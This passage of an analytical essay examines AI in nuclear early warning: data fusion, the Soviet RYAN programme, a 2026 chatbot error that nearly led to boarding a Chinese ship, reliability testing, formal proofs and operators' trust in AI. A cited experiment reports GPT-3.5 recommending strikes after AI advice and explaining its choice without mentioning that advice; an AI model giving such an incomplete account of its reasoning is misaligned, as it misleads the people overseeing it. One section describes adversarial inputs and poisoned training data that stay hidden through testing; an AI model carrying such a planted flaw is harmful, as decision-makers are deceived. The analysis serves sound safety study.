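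- Software converts images, messages and reports into comparable records, for instance by turning a photograph into a count of vehicles.
- It links records that concern the same unit, ship or person.
- It compares current activity with what is normal for the place and season.
- It combines the unusual signs into an estimate or a written assessment for an analyst.

The Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System to choose targets and assess damage. The system cross-references open sources with closed ones, such as military databases (Defense One, 2026). Predicting an attack would require linking sources in a similar way, but the judgement would be harder. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts, point out that machine learning can match "patterns of life", the regular rhythms of a person or organisation, almost instantly. They list better confidence in warnings as one of the opportunities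 new technology offers.

Data fusion could help most with identifying the payload. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China is thought to store nearly all of its nuclear warheads apart from their launchers, so arming a missile with one should involve activity that surveillance might detect. Suppose leaders think a missile has a 5% chance of being nuclear, and their surveillance would detect nine out of ten warhead movements. If it has detected none, the chance falls to about 0.5%, a reduction that the flight data could not have justified.

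Analysts have to do most of this work before the launch, because they need days of images to learn where the warheads are. It therefore belongs to strategic warning, where speed matters less.

Past intelligence about warheads was also often wrong. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba with nuclear warheads. American intelligence found the missiles but judged them to be conventional, so invasion planners underestimated the island's defences. During the missile crisis that year, Acton writes, American leaders assumed on little direct evidence that two types of Soviet aircraft were nuclear-armed. In 1973 a false belief that Soviet warheads were on their way to Egypt helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may in turn have prompted a Soviet alert. A fusion model would have to learn from assessments like these, and it would repeat their errors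 unless someone had since corrected them.

Why a missile was fired is harder to infer than what it carries. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of the Chinese exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Governments could detect the ships and aircraft, but the activity was consistent with political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. Precautions make the problem worse, because if one state raises its readiness in response to an uncertain warning, its opponent's software will register that as a new sign of danger.

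An opponent can also plant evidence. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues thought that deepfakes, already a risk in the conferences that assess an alarm, could also reach leaders through insecure channels. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (*AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Defense One, 2026). Faking the movement of a missile brigade would take more effort than faking a recording, so a careful system would give physical evidence more weight.

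### RYAN, an early attempt

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to use intelligence to predict a nuclear attack. Its programme, RYAN, took its name from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. It began in 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, feared that the United States was preparing a surprise attack.

KGB and military intelligence officers abroad had to look for signs of preparation and report them regularly. In London, these signs included lights on at night in government offices, the number of cars outside the Ministry of Defence, the movements of senior officials, and blood drives. Moscow also asked officers to track how much blood donors were paid, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid.

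The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. Its database held about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, according to a 1990 review by President George H. W. Bush's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The model set American strength at 100. The KGB reportedly considered the Soviet Union safe if it scored at least 60, and by 1984 its score had fallen to 45.

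A low score from the computer model could show that the Soviet Union was falling behind, but not that the United States intended to attack. The score reflected the designers' assumption that weakness would invite an attack.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later explained that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation of its fears.

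Combining many weak signs can exaggerate the danger even when every report is honest. If the signs are independent, the rule is

odds of attack after the signs = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is how many times more likely a sign is before an attack than at other times. Suppose that attacks come once a century on average, so the odds of one in any given week are about 1 to 5,200. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely before an attack, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to 16%. But if all ten come from a single military exercise, they provide no more evidence than one sign, and the true probability is 0.04%. If the program treated them as independent, it would overstate the probability by a factor of about 400.

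NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983 rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. A good rehearsal produces many of the same signs as the real procedures. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the exercise.

Modern AI could correct some of RYAN's mistakes. It could record which lights were on in a ministry every night for years, so that analysts knew what was normal, and it could check whether several signs had a common cause. But it would not make officers report honestly, and it would still have no real attack to learn from.

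### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

An intelligence report based on a mistaken AI assessment circulated in the US military during the war with Iran in spring 2026. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed on 18 September that it was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

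Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the report look like ordinary work.

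Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

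This was a case of intelligence analysis rather than missile warning, and no sensor had reported a launch. A chatbot that reads documents works very differently from a program that looks for rocket plumes, so the case is no evidence of how well plume-detection programs perform. It also doesn't show how often AI-assisted intelligence is wrong, because nobody has published a count of the correct reports. The account depends on anonymous sources, and the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying.

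The case is better evidence about data fusion. The chatbot had both open and secret sources, but this did not prevent the mistake. People were involved at every stage, yet the claim went from one analyst's query to an armed operation before anyone checked it properly. In November 2025, Shaw and colleagues had reported a similar warning from an interviewee, who said a polished AI briefing could lead a president to believe that subordinates had already assessed its contents.

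Officials had time to find the error by going back to the original intelligence because a boarding can be delayed. A president with seven minutes to decide would have little chance to order the same check. A false report that arrived days earlier could still influence that decision by raising the president's estimate of the danger. Shanahan warned in 2025 that AI in intelligence systems outside the nuclear chain could shape nuclear decisions in this way without leaders knowing. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A similar disclosure on the ship report might have prompted someone to check the manifest before the aircraft took off.

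Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to investigate both the case and reports that an AI targeting system used outdated map data in a strike on Minab in Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies still have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

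## Testing a system against an attack it has never seen

Suppose attacks come once a century on average. For nine out of ten peacetime alarms to be real, a warning system could then produce a false alarm only about once in 900 years. If a company promised a government that its AI system was this reliable, the obvious evidence to ask for would be a long trial without a false alarm.

### How long a trial would take

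If false alarms arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of getting through T years without one is

P(no false alarm in T years) = e^(−λT)

After a clean trial, a rate that would have made such a trial very unlikely is hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the rate at which e^(−λT) equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives

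highest plausible rate (at 95% confidence) = 3 / T

Showing that a system produces fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 years takes about 3,000 years of testing without a false alarm. If one occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4,700 years.

The table gives the highest plausible rate for shorter trials. The last column shows the resulting probability that a peacetime alarm is real, assuming as before that attacks occur once a century and the system detects 99% of them.

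| Trial without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Chance that a peacetime alarm is real at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 a year | 0.3% |
| 10 years | 1 every 3.3 years | 3% |
| 50 years | 1 every 17 years | 14% |
| 300 years | 1 every 100 years | 50% |
| 3,000 years | 1 every 1,000 years | 91% |

A manufacturer can test 1,000 engines for one year instead of one engine for 1,000 years. This doesn't work for a warning program. If 3,000 copies process the same satellite images, they all make the same mistakes at the same moment, so running them for a year provides only one year of testing.

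The rule also assumes the rate stays constant. A trial in quiet years is weak evidence of the rate in a crisis, which may be higher.

Missed attacks are even harder to test for. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need it to detect about 300 real attacks in a row, and no such attack has ever occurred.

### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Engineers who build flight computers met this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would shorten the wait to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would shorten it to 114 years.

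One false alarm per 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is roughly a thousand times less demanding than the flight computer's requirement and just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable (below 10⁻⁷ per hour). Confirming it would still take far more testing than any government could do.

Fixing faults as testers find them makes a system more reliable, but progress slows because the faults that cause frequent errors are found first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years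 of running. A warning program with 20 such faults could pass years of testing, yet together they would cause an error about every 250 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean trial should lead someone to expect if they have no other reason to trust the system. After t₀ years without a failure, the chance of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Ten years without a failure therefore justify 50% confidence in another ten, but only 1% confidence in another 1,000. Any greater confidence must come from evidence outside the trial, such as the developer's past successes. That evidence is usually weak too. If ten earlier systems from the same developer all met their requirements, a similar calculation gives the next one an 8% chance of falling short.

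Passengers' lives nevertheless depend on aircraft software that no one has tested for a million years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical limit for software errors because no available method could verify one with enough confidence. Regulators relied on good engineering practice instead.

A government could certify a warning system in the same way, but it would learn much less from operating it afterwards. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulate about 100 million hours in the air. That is some 380 years of operation per calendar year, compared with one for a national warning system.

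The difficulty has persisted since 1993. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Splitting the requirement between two sensors

Dual phenomenology seems to shorten the testing needed. If satellites and radar each produce a false alarm about every 20 months (0.6 a year) and their errors are independent, both will produce one on the same day only about once in 1,000 years. By the 3/T rule, five years without a false alarm from either sensor would be enough to show that each one's rate is no higher than 0.6 a year.

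This shortcut works only if the errors are independent, which testing can't establish either. Testers would again need 3,000 years without a double false alarm to show that a shared cause produces one less than once in 1,000 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about separately written programs that vote on an answer. If three programs each have a one-in-a-million chance of error on any run, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. A sunlit storm front could be difficult for any plume detector, whichever company trained it.

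Different physics is a better reason than different programmers to expect systems to fail independently, but the warning centre still relies on an engineering judgement that no feasible trial could confirm.

### Parnas on missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, joined a panel advising on the system's computers and resigned in June 1985. He explained why in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). His argument is also relevant to early warning, because SDI's software would have had to provide rapid warning of an attack and work out where the missiles came from and where they were going.

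Parnas pointed out that programmers have to make assumptions about the characteristics of enemy missiles when they choose how to recognise targets, sample data and filter out noise. An enemy can change some of those characteristics on the day of the attack. Programmers also can't test the system under realistic conditions. Even small changes to a military aircraft's software go through extensive ground and flight tests, and errors still turn up in battle. Programmers then fix them in the field, sometimes after flying to a ship by helicopter. A nuclear war would be over too soon for that. Parnas concluded that "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

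His argument is weaker for early warning than for missile defence. An SDI system would have been idle until the war started, while warning satellites observe real launches every day. If a program detected 10,000 real launches in a row, the 3/T rule would put its chance of missing a similar one below 0.03%, which would be strong evidence that it can detect single launches in peacetime.

Unlike 10,000 launches spread over a year, a large attack might involve hundreds of missiles launched together while the attacker jammed radars and disabled satellites. The resulting data would differ from anything in the daily record, and the system would have to interpret it on the first attempt.

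### Borning on nuclear warning computers

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) applied similar reasoning to the warning systems already in service. He argued that people can trust a complex system only after testing it under the conditions in which it has to work, which for nuclear warning include severe international tension. As far as the public knew, neither superpower had tested its system while both were on high alert, and deliberately creating many such periods would be unacceptably dangerous.

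Exercises and simulations don't make up for the lack of real attacks to test against, because designers test for the circumstances they have thought of. Borning retells how, on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had come down with a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. It's hard to imagine a test designer putting those four events into one scenario.

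Testing can also be dangerous. The most realistic test feeds a simulated attack into the working system, and in November 1979 such data caused one of the worst false alarms on record.

Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles in that incident or in 1980, because officers had enough time to notice that something was wrong. He argued that there was considerable doubt whether warning systems could ever be reliable enough for launch on warning, but he did not try to prove that a serious failure would happen. In *Scientific American* (1985), Ashton Carter had reported a similar worry that "an ineradicable residue of uncertainty" would remain in nuclear command systems as a whole, however good the equipment and training.

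### What learned models add

Parnas and Borning wrote about programs whose rules people had written. An engineer can read such a rule and ask whether it still makes sense when 300 missiles are launched at once. A machine-learning model has no such rules to read, so its developers depend even more on having the right examples to train and test it.

At a debate in Washington in January 2025, reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that computers should do the work they do best, such as recognising patterns and calculating flight paths, so that people have more time to decide. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, asked what data anyone would use to train a model for nuclear war, and said that none exists. Both can be right, because flight paths follow known physics and the archives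 contain thousands of real launches, but they contain no data on a large attack.

Developers can use simulations to make up for some of the missing data. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a physical model of rocket combustion could simulate the exhaust plumes of missiles that satellites have seldom observed. They add that simulated data is no substitute for large amounts of real data.

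A simulation is limited by its makers' assumptions. Suppose a team assumes that an attack would begin with ICBMs from known silos and simulates 100,000 attacks of that kind. It trains a model on 90,000 of them and tests it on the rest. A score of 99.9% shows that the model has learned what the simulator produces. If the real attack began with cruise missiles and interference with satellites, the score would not indicate how the model would perform, even if the team had simulated many more attacks under the same assumption.

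A team could make a simulation more realistic by combining 300 recordings of real missile plumes into one scene. The individual missiles would look right, but the team would still have to guess their timing, their launch points and what else the attacker would do.

A model can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs without any sign of it, which Hruby and Miller call brittle failure. In the 2025 tests by Pang and colleagues, neural networks missed more targets in unfamiliar images. A missed target leaves nothing on the screen, so an operator who saw only the detections would not know the miss rate had risen.

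The model's confidence is a poor safeguard. Borning reports that when the moon caused a false alarm in 1960, the warning system put the certainty of a massive Soviet attack at 99.9%. That figure depended on a model of the world that left out the moon. A neural network's confidence score likewise depends on its training examples, and it can be high for an image unlike any of them.

Scharre thought the worst case would be a system that predicted accurately for years in peacetime, then failed in a crisis. He compared it to self-driving cars, which have far more real data to learn from than an early warning system would, but have sometimes driven into concrete barriers and parked fire engines after performing well elsewhere. He also said that AI can't respond flexibly to new conditions. That is too strong for today's large general-purpose models, which can solve research problems that nobody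 had solved before, but closer to true of a small network trained only to recognise plumes. A general-purpose model might reason sensibly about a strange situation, but its developers would have no real attack on which to measure its accuracy.

Developers can reduce the problem by building in knowledge that doesn't come from the examples. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) covers the related task of detecting secret nuclear weapons development, where real cases are also rare. Speakers at the workshop found that adding physics and expert knowledge made otherwise intractable problems solvable, and the report includes a warning that models without it would lead to "spectacular failures in the wild". For missile warning, a designer could make the model reject any track that no rocket could follow. This would rule out many false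 alarms caused by nature, but the designer can't work out an enemy's plan of attack from physics.

### An opponent who chooses the input

A test score is an average over the test cases. If a model is right in 9,999 out of 10,000 scenes, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong about another scene drawn at random from the same source. Weather and sun glint are close enough to random for such a figure to be useful.

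An opponent chooses scenes deliberately. If it can find and reproduce one of the rare scenes that the model gets wrong, the chance of an error at that moment could be close to 100%, even though the average score remains 99.99%. The defender therefore needs to know how the model performs in the worst case an opponent could arrange, which the average score doesn't measure.

Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, describes experiments in which researchers made barely noticeable changes to images and caused neural networks to classify a school bus as an ostrich and a model turtle as a rifle. Neither network was built for missile warning, and the researchers controlled the images. An opponent trying to deceive a satellite would have to do it from a distance, probably without a copy of the model to practise on, and would have to deceive the radars as well. These conditions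 make the attack much harder, but the defender can't measure how much harder because it doesn't know what the opponent has learned about the system.

Corrupted training data poses a separate risk. Hruby and Miller explain that if someone inserts misleading examples before training, the model can learn a mistake that is often difficult to detect until it causes harm. The model might still perform normally on every ordinary test. An opponent who had planted such a mistake would have good reason to keep it hidden in peacetime, so years of successful operation would be almost no evidence that the mistake was absent.

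An attacker might tamper with an early warning system to hide a real strike or to create a false one. Hruby and Miller also mention a third party that fakes signs of an incoming strike as a diversion. Developers can make such tampering harder by testing the model against known tricks and by protecting and checking their data. But these tests, like tests against known circumstances, cover only what the testers thought of.

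### Running the system silently

Engineers could gather evidence safely by running the new system alongside the present one on live data, without showing its answers to anyone who makes decisions, so that a false alarm could not prompt a response. They would record every case in which the two systems disagreed and find out which was right.

Silent running is very good at exposing common faults, but it is likely to miss rare ones. Over ten years, it has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that causes a false alarm at least once every 3.3 years on average, but only a 1% chance of revealing one that causes a false alarm every 1,000 years.

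Updates make this worse because, strictly speaking, a retrained model is a new system and its trial has to start again. A developer who retrains the model every year never accumulates more than one year without a false alarm, so by the 3/T rule the trial can't rule out a rate of three false alarms a year. Small changes aren't necessarily safe either. Borning cites an estimate that between 20% and 50% of software fixes introduce a new error. One such fix delayed the first launch of the space shuttle. It corrected an earlier timing error but left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronise when the crew switched them on.

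A warning centre could freeze the model for the length of the trial. But the satellites are changing, so a frozen model would stop matching its sensors and become less accurate as the trial went on.

### Replaying archived launches

Replaying old data is much faster, since a computer can process years of recordings in days. In Butler and Finelli's flight-computer example, the average test lasts 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second and testers run it in real time. The average falls to about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

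They doubted that many real-time systems could benefit, but a warning system might, because its developers already have the recordings. The amount of distinct data then limits what the test can show. If an archive covers 50 years and a program processes all of it without a false alarm, the test has shown a false alarm rate below one in 17 years. Replaying the archive 60 times doesn't provide 3,000 years of evidence, because the program will give the same answers to the same recordings.

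Developers must also keep the test recordings out of the training data. If they train a model on 40 of the 50 years, only ten are left for the test, and the result goes back to one false alarm every 3.3 years. They could also replay the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, which any new system ought to pass, but every developer knows about those cases, so passing is little evidence of how a system would handle the next one.

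Replaying old recordings is most convincing as a test of whether a system misses launches, because each recording of a real missile is a separate test. Replay can show that a new program finds faint or unusual rockets that the old one missed, but the archive contains no nuclear attack to test it on.

### Comparing it with today's system

It may seem unfair to demand 3,000 years of evidence for a new system when the present one has never had that much. Scharre said that nuclear command and control requires "zero tolerance for failures", but by that standard the American system, which raised about one serious false alarm a year between 1977 and 1983, should never have entered service. Borders and colleagues take the more practical view that AI doesn't have to be perfect to be helpful. Refusing a better system would leave the world with more false alarms.

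How long it takes to show an improvement depends on how good the present system is.

| Serious false alarms from the present system | Clean years needed to show that a new system has fewer |
|---|---|
| 1 a year | 3 |
| 1 every 10 years | 30 |
| 1 every 100 years | 300 |

A three-year silent trial could have shown that a new system was better than the one in service around 1980. The current American false-alarm rate isn't public, but if the system has improved as much as its operators hoped, the same comparison could now take decades.

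Engineers could get an answer sooner by counting minor errors. Between 1977 and 1983, American officers evaluated an average of 143 possible threats a year. If a new program had raised only half as many without missing a real launch, engineers would have seen the improvement within months. But this would not have shown that the rate of serious false alarms had also halved, since these can have different causes, such as the faulty chip of June 1980.

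Littlewood and Strigini use an alarm system to show how difficult it is to compare a new system with the one it replaces. An alarm system's contribution to safety depends on how often it raises false alarms, how often it misses real danger, how it presents information and how its operators have learned to respond. The comparison is easy only if the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one, but an AI system that did so would have little point. One that behaved differently might raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, and the record of real attacks is too short to reveal the increase in missed attacks.

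The comparison is therefore most useful for a modest addition, such as a program that rejects sun glint while the existing software keeps running. A new component needs less evidence when it can change less. Littlewood and Strigini more generally recommend designing the larger system so that no single piece of software has to be extraordinarily reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for instance, did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well they had built it. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* goes further and recommends keeping AI and other technologies that engineers can't assure out of the most crucial systems.

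### Machine-checked proofs

The 3/T rule seems not to apply to a mathematical proof, because a proof can cover every possible input instead of a sample. To prove a program correct, engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. They then write a series of logical steps showing that the code always meets the specification. A second program, the proof checker, verifies each step.

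In 1985, proving a program correct was practical only for small programs. Parnas had seen no proofs of programs longer than 500 lines, and he thought it inconceivable that anyone could convincingly prove even a small part of the SDI software correct. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs.

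The reply has held up better on the size of programs. In 2009, after years of work, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. AI can now do much of that work, since current models write machine-checked proofs even in research mathematics. Engineers have to trust the checker, which is a much smaller program, but not the model that wrote the proof, because the checker will reject any false step.

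Formal proof could be very valuable for some parts of a warning system. Engineers could prove that the software never changes the number of missiles in a message, or that a message marked as a test can never appear on a live display, as simulated data did in 1979. A proof can rule out such errors on every path through the software, whereas testing can only check a sample.

A proof still depends on its assumptions about the equipment. A failed chip caused the false alarm of June 1980, so proving the message software correct would not have prevented it. Borning notes that the messages lacked the standard checks for transmission errors. A more useful specification would have required the receiving computer to reject any message that failed such a check, but someone would have had to think of that requirement before writing the proof.

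A more basic limit is that a proof connects two formal descriptions, the code and the specification, but can't show that the specification describes the world correctly. Borning again uses the moon as an example. Engineers could have proved in 1960 that the radar program did exactly what its specification required, and it would still have reported an attack when the moon rose, because nobody had mentioned the moon in the specification. Smith (1985) examined the same limits of program proofs in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in the proofs themselves, as they now have, but thought the formal description might still not match reality.

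To prove that a neural network recognises every missile plume, engineers would need an exact mathematical definition of a plume in terms of pixel values. If they had one, they could write an ordinary program and would not need the network. They can prove narrower properties, for example that no change below a certain size to a particular image will alter the network's answer. Such a proof helps with small disturbances to familiar images, but it doesn't cover a new kind of missile or a scene that nobody has recorded.

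AI could help with the specification too. A model that searched the scientific literature for everything that can return a strong radar echo would probably list the moon, and it might find other things the engineers had overlooked. Each addition would improve the specification, but no proof checker can confirm that the list is complete, because that depends on the world and on what an attacker decides to do.

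## Having people check the machine's answer in time

Since no government can test a warning program against a real nuclear attack, the main remaining safeguard is a person who can catch its mistakes. That person needs four things:

- **Independent information**, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the program itself
- **Time** to compare that evidence with the program's answer
- **Skill** to judge which of them is right
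- **Authority** to reject or downgrade the alarm.

Someone who lacks any of these can approve the program's answer but can't really check it.

People checking a machine's answer can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the answer without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. The table applies both tendencies to the earlier peacetime example, in which the system detects 99% of attacks and only 9% of its alarms are real. The acceptance rates are invented for illustration.

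| Checker | False alarms accepted | Real alarms accepted | Chance that an accepted alarm is real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 9% | 1% |
| Rarely questions the program | 90% | 99% | 10% | 2% |
| Checks well | 10% | 95% | 48% | 6% |
| Distrusts the program | 10% | 50% | 33% | About 50% |

A good checker makes an accepted alarm about five times as likely to be real, but also causes a few more attacks to be missed. A checker who rarely questions the program makes almost no difference. A checker who distrusts the program rejects as many false alarms as the good checker, but also rejects half of the real ones.

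### Who could check a missile warning

Three people could catch a mistake before the United States acted on it. The times below follow Blair's timeline.

| | Watch officer | Commander of NORAD | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Only with access to the raw sensor data | Other satellites and intelligence, but no radar report at first | Only what officers and advisers report |
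| Time | Less than three minutes | Part of the same three minutes | About seven minutes for ICBMs, possibly none for a submarine missile |
| Skill | Yes, for ordinary launches and faults | Yes, for ordinary launches and faults | Little |
| Authority | Can report doubts | Decides the assessment | Decides the response |

None of them has all four when the first warning arrives.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023) describes how a watch officer could lose the ability to check an alarm. In its hypothetical scenario, set in 2028, a sergeant at Buckley has always compared alarms with the sensor's settings and raw output. New machine-learning tools then make the raw data inaccessible, and he has been trained to evaluate and report a warning in less than two minutes. He is still supposed to check the tools' answer, but that answer is the only evidence he has.

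The sergeant would also have reason to trust the program too much. As Falcone and colleagues point out, attacks are so rare that a warning system is nearly always right when it indicates that there isn't one. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every time so far, but it would be useless because it could never detect an attack. Years of correct "no attack" reports therefore don't show whether the next alarm is real.

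Releasing a warning to forces abroad requires two separate actions, a rule that the instruction says is meant to prevent inadvertent releases. A site commander can relax it in a crisis. Hayes stresses that it isn't a two-person rule. The same operator takes both actions while looking at the same screen, so the rule can stop an accidental release but can't correct the operator's mistaken belief.

A separate unit, the Missile Warning Center, decides whether such reports are true. It can use all available information, so its check is more independent. However, it hears the first voice report at the same moment as the forces abroad, who therefore have the warning before the center can verify it. Warning them before the check is acceptable when a false report only sends troops to shelter.

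When assessing a possible attack on North America, NORAD's commander has more information than a watch officer. A dedicated staff compares data from different sources and recommends an assessment. But the first assessment is due several minutes before the radars can detect an ICBM, so the commander must base it on the infrared report alone. Some doubt wouldn't stop the process, because medium confidence is enough to alert the president. The commander can check the warning much better once radar data arrives, but by then the president is already deliberating.

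The president has complete authority over the response but depends on others for the facts. The most useful question a president could ask may be whether the radars have confirmed the attack, and asking it takes no technical skill. The answer helps only if it arrives in time and the radar assessment is independent of the satellite one.

### Experiments on trusting AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a randomly right or wrong suggestion, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

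People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The chance of switching after AI advice was 19% among those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% in the middle and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. (Switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.)

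*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer for themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

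The cadets' lower rate suggests that military training can help, although the study can't separate its effect from other differences between the groups. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate. But a warning program could truthfully be described that way after being tested on thousands of ordinary launches, and its operators might then trust it just as much in an attack unlike any of them.

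Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials matches the expected total of easy rounds with AI advice, so the trials seem to include rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

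Both studies asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. A watch officer would often see the program's answer first, which could make it harder to form an independent view. Warning centres could have one officer assess the raw data before seeing the program's answer, but this would use up some of the time the program saved.

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, describes an experiment closer to the nuclear case. In it, 113 people read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning signs. For each crisis, participants had one minute and 45 seconds, or about four seconds per sign, to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. In the last crisis the signs looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

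| Participants' experience in the first four crises | Launched in the last one |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| Consistently reliable AI advice | 31.4% |
| AI advice that failed badly once | 9.1% |

Four crises with a reliable AI more than tripled the share of participants who launched. But the percentages correspond to only about 3, 11 and 4 people, and 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Tao also notes that no group received the same advice from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. The AI was predicting an attack, which is closer to intelligence work than to identifying missiles in flight.

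The third group's result suggests that a simple remedy is to let crews see their AI fail during training. Crews might then begin to doubt correct warnings, though, and the last crisis wasn't designed to measure that risk.

A second AI may not help as a checker if it can read the first one's answer. Tao gave two language models the same crises, ten times for each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the last crisis. With consistently reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained its decision without mentioning the advice. Current models are far more capable and might behave differently, but a checker that works from the sensor data alone would avoid the problem.

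Soldiers can also be too sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. The stakes of a nuclear warning might make officers similarly cautious. But rejecting a real missile warning could leave the country's silo missiles to be destroyed, while rejecting a proposed target usually loses only an opportunity. High stakes could therefore make a watch officer either more or less willing to accept the machine's warning.

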